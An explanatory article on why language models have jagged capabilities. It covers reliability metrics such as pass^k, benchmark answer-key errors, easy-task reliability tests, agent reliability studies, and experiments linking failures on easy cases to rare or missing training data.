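# Jagged capability frontiers in large language models, and why more in-distribution data can bring diminishing returns on reliability

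## What do "jagged", "reliable" and "in-distribution" mean?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents" that write software or handle customer requests with little supervision. They solve problems that most experts can't, yet sometimes fail at tasks a child can do. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier because the boundary between what a model does well and what it fails at is uneven. A model can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to people. Some researchers think the boundary is fractal, with new gaps at every finer level of detail.

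The benefit of more training data depends on which data developers add and on whether they want the model to succeed at a task sometimes or nearly always.

### The jagged frontier

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. People find the multiplication hard to do in their heads and the boxes easy to draw. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

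Moravec's paradox is poorly supported as a general law. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true because AI researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Ignoring these leaves only the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. A similar selection effect can make models seem more jagged than they are, because people share odd failures and not routine successes. But jaggedness is a weaker claim than Moravec's. It requires only that difficulty for people be a poor guide to where a model will fail, not that hard things be easy for machines and easy things hard.

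The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), a study run with Boston Consulting Group that tested 758 of its consultants on realistic assignments. After each consultant did a baseline task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it. About half of the consultants (385) did 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. On average, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and earned quality grades about 32% higher than those without it.

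The other 373 consultants worked on a business case in which they had to advise a company's chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 would miss them if a consultant just pasted everything in. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview. On average, the two GPT-4 groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. Graders who did not know the right answer still rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

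These figures are out of date, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023 and today's models are far stronger. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and the peer-reviewed version only in March 2026, as the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts. The experiment also had just one task outside the frontier, which the researchers designed to be difficult for AI. It therefore showed that such tasks existed among a consultant's ordinary work, but not how common they were. The experiment did not test the model alone, so its frontier was the line where AI assistance stops helping people and starts to harm their work, whereas later writers mostly use the word for what a model can do by itself.

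Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave the idea its second name, "jagged intelligence", in a social media post in July 2024. He meant that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that had just wrongly answered which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, pointed to the earlier paper, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it after all (exchange reproduced in O'Toole, 2026, *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*).

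Jaggedness is defined relative to human performance. Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards", and Metz (2026) keeps that qualifier in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares a model's score on each task with the human average, in units of how widely people's scores vary. Its jaggedness index condenses these comparisons into one number. A model scores zero, and counts as smooth, if it is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them on every task. The baseline has to be a group of people because no individual is equally good at everything.

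Jaggedness is therefore separate from overall quality. A model can improve at every task and still become more jagged if it improves fastest where it was already strongest.

### How training works

A model acquires its abilities in several stages, beginning with next-word prediction. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make that word more likely. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion of these numbers. Developers repeat the procedure over web pages,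 books, transcripts and whatever other text they can get. Common kinds of sentences therefore contribute more corrections than rare ones.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on smaller and more selective material, such as conversations, instructions with good responses, and computer programs. Workers also compare several responses to the same request and choose the best, and developers use those choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer.

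A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on its own attempts at problems. The model usually tries each problem many times, and an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong. The check may compare the result with a known answer or run a program against tests. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's view that this became the major new stage of training in 2025, and that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. The method needs problems whose answers a fixed procedure can grade. Raschka (2025) notes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that this typically means mathematics and code. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, contrasts these with business strategy and planning a child's summer camps,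 where a good reward signal is hard to find.

### Two ways of adding in-distribution data

A data distribution is a population of cases together with how often each kind of case comes up. An agent's overall success rate in testing depends on these frequencies, as in an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026). Suppose that an agent is given one task 75% of the time and succeeds in 20% of attempts, and is given another task 25% of the time and succeeds in 80%. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. If the two tasks were equally frequent, the same agent would score 50%.

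A case is in-distribution when it comes from the same population as the training data, with the same frequencies. Models tend to do well on such cases and, according to the Yale Review essay, struggle with tasks that differ enough from what they trained on. The advice to "add more in-distribution data" can mean two different things.

Suppose a company trains a model to answer customer emails. It has a million old emails to train on, and about one in 10,000 comes from the heir of a customer who has died. If the company collects another million emails from the same inbox, it gets *more of the same data*, meaning further random samples from the distribution the model already trains on. The new batch will contain about 100 emails from heirs. Most of the rest will resemble emails the model already answers correctly.

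Now suppose the company starts selling insurance, which none of the old emails mention. The company writes or collects examples about insurance and adds them to the training data. This changes the training distribution, so emails about insurance go from out-of-distribution to in-distribution. This is *training on tasks not covered before*, and the first hundred examples may teach the model a lot because the earlier data had none on that subject.

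People call both adding a second million emails and adding the insurance examples "adding in-distribution data", but an argument about one has little bearing on the other. Someone who claims that data brings diminishing returns usually means the emails, while someone who points out that models keep getting better in new fields is more likely thinking of the insurance examples. They can seem to contradict each other even when they agree on all the facts.

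Models can improve quickly in a field once training covers it, as they did in mathematics. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, Mollick writes that hard mathematics was outside the frontier until recently, and that ability rose quickly once it had become an obvious barrier for AI companies to work on. Toner attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning with a good reward signal, which gave models practice on kinds of problems that earlier training had covered thinly.

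The division is not exact. Training on some tasks can improve others, an effect known as transfer, so a task may be partly covered before anyone adds examples of it. The emails from heirs are also hard to classify. They belong to the original distribution, but to its long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare and together make up a sizeable share. If the company sought out such emails, or wrote a few thousand itself, because the model gets them wrong, they would be targeted data. They would add no new subject but would change how often such cases appear in the training data, so they would not be more of the same.

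### Capability, reliability and nines

A model's output usually involves some chance, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore run the same task repeatedly and measure separately whether the model can do it at all and whether it does it every time.

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It measures capability and suits work where a check can pick out the good attempt, such as code that must pass a test suite. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and it measures reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer and nobody can pick the best of several.

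Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time and someone asks it the same question four times. If its errors are independent, meaning that a failure on one attempt makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely, then:

- pass@4 = 1 − 0.05⁴, or about 99.999%
- pass^4 = 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%

The model is almost perfect by the first measure, but by the second it gives at least one wrong answer in nearly a fifth of such sets of four.

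The assumption of independence holds, at best, within a single task. Success rates differ between tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu stress, and an average hides the difference. A second model might also score 95% by answering 95 of 100 questions correctly every time and the other five never. Its pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 95%. Retrying would not help, but the failures would be limited to the same five questions, so someone could find them. Raising the overall average to the fourth power gives the wrong pass^4 for such a model, so evaluators compute pass^k for each task and then average the results.

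Evaluators estimate pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k runs of a task, from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight, and in 15 of them all four are successes. The *τ-bench* estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 21%. Pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, is estimated at 100%, because any four of the eight runs include a success. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

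Exact repetition is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) divides reliability into consistency (behaving the same way under identical conditions), robustness (holding up when conditions change), predictability (recognizing when it is likely to fail) and safety. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. Pass^k mainly measures consistency. To measure robustness, a tester also has to vary the task slightly, for instance by rewording the question or changing its numbers.

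Engineers describe very reliable systems by counting nines, because percentages become awkward. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so 90% correct is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score, but failures fall from one in 100 attempts to one in 1,000. A test with 100 questions can barely detect this improvement. The better model would most likely make no mistakes, but the worse one also has more than a one-in-three chance of making none.

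## How reliable are today's models on easy tasks?

For years, the standard tests were too flawed to measure reliability on easy tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and many answer keys contain mistakes. When a model scores 97%, the other 3% may be the model's errors, errors in the key, or both, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the model is nearly perfect or still gets one simple question in 50 wrong.

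### Mistakes in the answer key

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers move on from a benchmark before models get every question right. They usually release a benchmark when models get less than half of it right. Scores then climb and level off, often at 90% to 95%. At that point researchers call the benchmark saturated, blame the remaining errors on bad questions, and move on to a harder one, so developers have little reason to work on the last few percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, leading models reached about 95%, and some developers stopped reporting the score.

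The MIT researchers wanted to know what was in that last 5%. They took 15 older benchmarks covering math, logic, reading, tables, common sense and photographs, and drew random subsets from many of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the answer key. They threw out badly written questions and corrected the key when only the key was wrong.

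Some questions in tests of easy tasks are themselves faulty. One elementary math problem said that someone had 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2. A GSM8K problem began with ten stalls of cows and later divided new cows among twenty stalls. Of 300 problems from SVAMP, another set of elementary math problems, researchers discarded 27 and corrected the answers to three. They also discarded 352 of 600 questions about photographs. These counts are minimums, because the researchers did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key.

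"Platinum" benchmarks are test sets cleaned of bad questions and wrong answer keys, so a perfect score is possible and any wrong answer is the model's own. On most of the 15 benchmarks, those flaws explained more than half of the apparent failures, but the rest were real errors by the models. On most of the cleaned sets, no model answered every question correctly.

Some of the real errors were on very simple questions. In one question, a person without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not identify "it" as the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. This error is regular enough to be a bias, so running the question again would not fix it.

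The models in this study were current in January 2025, and newer ones have replaced them all. The specific mistakes the study found are therefore weak evidence about today's models.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct evidence on current models comes from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on Kaggle on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 20 subcategories of basic ability, such as counting objects, identifying colors, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Of these prompts, 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

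The researchers began with posts on X and Reddit about elementary mistakes by newly released models, and expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts. Many of the prompts tested several skills at once, which made failures hard to interpret, so the researchers divided the material into 23 single skills and wrote new prompts for each. They later dropped three of the skills.

A new prompt had to meet three conditions:

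- It tested only one skill.
- At least one of five models gave at least one wrong answer in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the researchers did this screening in May and June 2026.
- Reviewers agreed that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure at it would look absurd.

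The final version of Humanity's First Exam is based on 136 of 321 "seed" prompts. At least three out of four human raters answered each of those 136 correctly, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each seed belongs to a family of four prompts, with three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

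The researchers tested 18 models, including the most capable ones and the faster, cheaper ones. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main score, *family pass^4*, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

Under this rule, one wrong answer can greatly lower a family's score. Kelly and colleagues build on the *τ-bench* method of estimating pass^4, which gives a prompt answered correctly five times out of six a score of only one third, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers exclude the wrong one. The whole family would then score one third even if the model made no other mistake in it.

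The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires at least one success. On family pass^4, which requires success every time, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, according to Faisal. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of roughly four or five percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little.

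The low scores mostly reflect inconsistency rather than inability. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 of the models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that even the least reliable could do nearly all of the tasks on some attempt. Family pass@4 never fell below 98.5%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

### Errors cluster in a few families

Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. How often it should pass a whole family of prompts depends on how its errors are spread across families.

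Suppose first that errors are independent and equally likely on every prompt. The chance of 16 right answers would then be 0.978 multiplied by itself 16 times. Now suppose instead that all the errors come from a few families in which Astra gets every answer wrong. It would then fail 2.2% of families and pass the rest. The measured score lies between these extremes:

- errors spread evenly: 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%
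- measured family pass^4: 92.4%
- errors confined to families that always fail: 97.8%

The same holds for the top five as a group. Their single-attempt scores were 96% to 98%, and their family pass^4 scores were 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were spread evenly, the family pass^4 scores would have been about 52% to 72%.

Some families are therefore much more error-prone than others. Differences between the four prompts *within* a family can't explain the gap. If every family had one hard prompt and three easy ones, the score would fall below 70%.

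Astra's 7.6% shortfall is equivalent to about 10 of the 136 families. If all of its wrong answers came from 10 families, it would be wrong about 29% of the time in those families and never in the others. In reality, a few errors probably fell in other families. But Astra scored 100% on family pass@4, so it did not fail any family outright. It seems dependable on most of these easy tasks and erratic on a few.

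These weak spots are easy to miss. A person who tries a prompt that the model gets right 71% of the time will usually see a correct answer and may conclude that the model can be trusted with such questions. Repeated testing would expose the problem, and because the errors are concentrated in certain families of prompts, a developer could then look for what those families have in common.

Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. This is partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include an image, but the figures still imply that errors were about twice as common on prompts with images as on text-only prompts. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

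### Why the scores are not everyday failure rates

The exam's main limitation is that its prompts are not a random sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one model had already failed it and the failure would surprise people. They also discarded prompts that all five screening models answered correctly on all four attempts. The exam therefore leaves out many easy tasks that models do without trouble, so its scores probably understate models' reliability on easy tasks in general. Correcting for this would require knowing how many candidate prompts the screening removed and how often people ask each kind of question.

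The MIT researchers built the platinum benchmarks by removing only faulty items from existing tests, not by selecting questions that models had failed. Models still made real errors on them, so failures on easy questions were not just a product of selective collection, at least in early 2025.

The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, below the 96% to 98% of the top five models, so the exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. If the raters' errors were spread evenly, a typical rater would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, so the real figure would be higher. "Easy" here means that most people can do the task, though they sometimes make mistakes, such as miscounting coffee mugs.

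Benchmark size also limits how well rare failures can be measured. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide large differences in how often models fail, and that measuring very rare failures takes a prohibitive number of model outputs. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent attempts, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish three nines, or one failure in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without an error, while five nines, or one failure in 100,000, would take about 300,000.

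Humanity's First Exam collects 3,264 answers from each model, but they come from only 136 task families. Errors cluster by family, so extra answers within a family reveal little about tasks outside it. The exam therefore can't establish 99.9% reliability on easy tasks in general, though 3,264 independent answers could. If the families were a random sample of easy tasks and a model passed all 136, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 2.2% of such families.

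### Reliability in agents

Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. Agents are harder to test because they take many steps, use tools, and can reach the same goal in different ways. A group at Princeton University has measured agents' consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, the four dimensions of reliability set out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

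The group tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on two benchmarks. GAIA contains open-ended questions that require an assistant to look things up and combine several steps. The airline part of *τ-bench* is more structured. The agent plays a customer service representative who must follow the airline's rules when dealing with simulated customers.

Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, according to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a web page that updates the paper's results. Reliability improved moderately on the more structured tasks but barely on open-ended ones, even with the latest models. The group warns that an agent's results on one kind of task poorly predict its results on another, so two benchmarks aren't enough to establish how reliable agents are in general.

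The overall figure combines measures that moved in different directions. Consistency remained low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and their computing use varied widely between runs. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more from run to run. But a consistent model isn't necessarily useful, because a small model that fails a task every time also counts as consistent.

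The same distinction helps reconcile Princeton's results with Humanity's First Exam, in which the best model passed five times as many families as the weakest. Family pass^4 counts only consistent success, so it rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if the model's behavior varies as much as before on the tasks that are still hard for it. Princeton's measures try to separate consistency from accuracy, so a model can make a large gain in pass^k without becoming more consistent by those measures.

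Most agents were robust to tool problems such as technical faults, and many scored near the top of the scale. Their sensitivity to wording varied much more, and some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about ordinary requests. It studies "cousin prompts", which express similar intentions with small differences, and argues that a near-perfect score on a standard instruction-following test does not guarantee reliable results across them. People rarely phrase requests the way a benchmark does, so this weakness matters more in practice than a fixed test would suggest.

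Predictability has two parts. *Calibration* means an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. *Discrimination* means the agent is more confident on tasks it will get right than on those it will get wrong. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. In recent models, calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on some tests and got worse on others.

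The newest models also committed fewer safety violations. Their most common violations involved money, such as charging a customer the wrong amount or issuing an incorrect refund. Even rare failures of this kind can be costly, so a low violation rate alone does not make an agent safe to leave unsupervised. The Princeton group argues that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but that 90% success with unpredictable failures is not enough for an automated customer service agent.

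Faulty grading affected these tests too. When the group used only *τ-bench* tasks that it had checked for grading errors, scores for safety and predictability rose for almost every model. Some of the apparent unreliability had come from mistakes in the test, as in the older benchmarks that the MIT group cleaned.

The Princeton group thinks that calibration and safety improved because developers worked on them deliberately, and that consistency and discrimination have lagged because developers have not yet made them explicit goals. The uneven progress fits this explanation, but it would look much the same if consistency and discrimination were harder to train. To tell the two explanations apart, developers would have to train directly for consistency and measure whether it rises.

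## How can a model solve hard cases and fail easy ones?

A model can learn hard cases well and still fail easy ones if its training data contained almost no easy ones. This is difficult to demonstrate with a chatbot because nobody has an exact count of how often each kind of case occurs in its training text. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small language model from scratch on a single game whose positions researchers have counted.

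### A model trained on one puzzle

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides neighboring tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order from 1 to 15. Bhatia turned solutions into text made of tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a period. The first 16 tokens of each solution describe the starting board. Each later token names the next tile to move, so predicting it amounts to choosing a move. The period marks the end of the game.

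Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and ran a conventional solving algorithm, the "teacher", on each one. He then trained a GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, on the million solutions and nothing else. Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. After training, it solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards (99.9%), 2,996 with exactly the teacher's moves and two by a different route. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training data covered about 0.00001% of them.

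Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that had no room to move. It also made a few moves and lost when he gave it an already solved board, where the correct output is just a period.

The model assigned its wrong first moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong. Retrying wouldn't help either, because Bhatia always took the most probable token. The model would fail these boards in the same way every time, so both pass@k and pass^k would be zero.

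### Why the easy boards were missing

A random board is nearly always well scrambled, just as a shuffled deck of cards is nearly always out of order. Bhatia took his figures from Korf and Schultze, in *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, who in 2005 completed the first full search of the puzzle's positions. Most boards are at least 30 moves from solved, even with perfect play. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves. It follows that:

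- a million random training boards contain, on average, a third of one such board
- the chance that they contain none at all is about 72%
- 3,000 random test boards have about a one-in-1,000 chance of containing one
- a developer would need about three billion random boards to collect 1,000 of them

The last figure is 3,000 times the size of Bhatia's training set, but even that many boards would probably leave out the ones he used to expose the failure. Only one board is solved, and only two are one move away, because the solved board has its gap in a corner and just two tiles can slide into it. Three billion random draws from the 10.46 trillion boards would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of including any of these three.

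The simplest way to target the training data is to generate easy boards directly. A program can start from the solved board and make up to 20 random legal moves, so the result is never more than 20 moves from the solution. The teacher can then solve these boards to produce training examples.

The easy boards are, strictly speaking, in-distribution, although Bhatia describes the model's failure on them as an inability to generalize out of distribution. A random draw can produce them, just as a random batch of customer emails can include one from an heir, but they are so rare that a million draws will usually miss them. His plot of accuracy by difficulty fits this explanation, since accuracy is nearly perfect at the difficulties that dominate the training data and drops sharply on easier boards. The test score of 99.9% was correct, but it measured accuracy only on the kind of board that random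 sampling usually produces.

Every solution passes through a board one move from solved, so the training data contained a million examples of the final move. But the text never spelled out that position, and the model had to infer it from the starting board and the moves that followed, usually a long series. When Bhatia wrote the same position as 16 tokens at the start of a sentence, it was a new kind of text for the model, although a person would see the same board. Whether a case is familiar to a model therefore depends on how the training data presents it, as well as on the underlying problem.

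Bhatia's model learned in the opposite order from people, who usually start with easy boards and work up. We tend to assume that anyone who can solve a hard puzzle can solve an easy one, because people nearly always learn the easy ones first.

### Common and rare tasks in ordinary text

Researchers had already found a milder version of this effect in models trained on web text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao et al. (2023) argued that training a model to predict the next word should still affect how it performs when people use it for something else. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common in text, when the correct answer is likely text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

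One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a standard way to hide spoilers and punchlines online, and it is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. The same procedure decodes both. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

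GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It got the wrong answer when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use.

Comparisons between tasks leave some room for doubt, since a rare version might be harder in some way that has nothing to do with its frequency. The researchers therefore also kept the task fixed and changed only how probable the answer was as a piece of English. GPT-4's accuracy still changed considerably:

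| Task | What the researchers varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | How probable the answer is | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How probable the answer is | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | How probable the input is | 21% | 11% |

Probability should not matter in any of these tasks, because the rule fully determines the answer. But a model that predicts text has evidence about the next word from both the rule applied to the input and the words that usually follow the text so far. When the two disagree, the model sometimes produces the usual words. The sentence about the apocalypse is fluent English that begins much like the correct answer but has little to do with the rest of the code. The same bias can affect counting. Given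 a list of 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text.

GPT-4 failed less completely than the puzzle model. Its accuracy was lower on improbable sentences, but it still decoded 13% of them correctly, so it had some ability to do the task, though not reliably. Bhatia's model had almost certainly never trained on a nearly solved starting board, while GPT-4 had presumably trained on a few examples of most shifts.

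### Reasoning models narrow the gap

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it answered without writing out long intermediate steps, as later models do. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering.

With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. On acronyms, it scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They asked o1 to sort words that all began with the letter "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also gave it coded messages that decoded to less probable sentences,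 and a shift of 13 was again easier than a shift of 12.

The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also tended to produce more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. On shift ciphers and acronyms, it used far more tokens for the rare version of the task than for the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. A rare case can therefore be harder for a model without causing more mistakes, as long as the model can use enough reasoning tokens.

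*Strategy-Induct* (2026) suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from the model not using a method it could follow. The paper describes a way to generate written task instructions automatically. On shift ciphers, these instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they covered what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini on its low setting. With a shift of 10, however, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably while GPT-4o got worse. All of these models are well behind today's best, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the current size of the gap.

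### Chance in training

Two models trained on identical data can still end up with different gaps. A number called the random seed determines the random internal numbers a model starts with and the random order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same models from different seeds to see how much the seed matters.

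Researchers first trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 copies of each model size using different random seeds, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. Models with only one layer failed on the longer sums with every seed, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

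The researchers then used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training a large model from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took the finished model, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it again. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

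With the smaller Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, the results depended on how much of the training mixture was MMLU:

- At 5%, most copies scored close to zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers.
- At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, which is what random guessing among four options would achieve.
- Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

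A model three times the size did not split at 10%, so either more relevant data or a larger model was enough to remove the role of luck. The groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, which is a modest skill. But the copies' loss on the training data, the usual measure of training progress, formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer watching only that measure would not have known which copies had failed to learn the format.

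Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn English statements into questions. In simple sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that has barked is asleep". The correct question starts with "Is", but a model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Has". Of 80 six-layer models, most applied the correct rule 100% of the time in testing, and some applied it 0% of the time. The models that scored 0% had consistently learned a different rule that fit the training examples equally well.

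Replacing two layers of a finished model is only a rough substitute for training it again. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied complete training runs of Pythia, a set of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Given the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model had to predict the next 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, though at different points in training.

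Each model learned the skill abruptly, when it learned which earlier tokens to draw on for its prediction. The researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the skill appeared, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version mainly lacked a way to find the relevant information in the text.

In these experiments, chance mattered most for skills that a model could only just learn given its size and data. Rare cases are more likely to require such skills, so chance probably adds to the effect of frequency. A company that trains one very large model uses only one seed, and there is no estimate of how different the model's weak spots would be with another. The training seed also does not explain why a finished model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, as models did in Humanity's First Exam.

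### What a one-game model can and can't show

Bhatia's experiment shows that training a model to predict the next token on an uneven sample is enough to make it solve hard cases and fail easy ones. Ambiguous wording and a mistaken answer key can't explain the failures, because the puzzle has neither. The experiment does not show how often this happens in models trained on most of the web.

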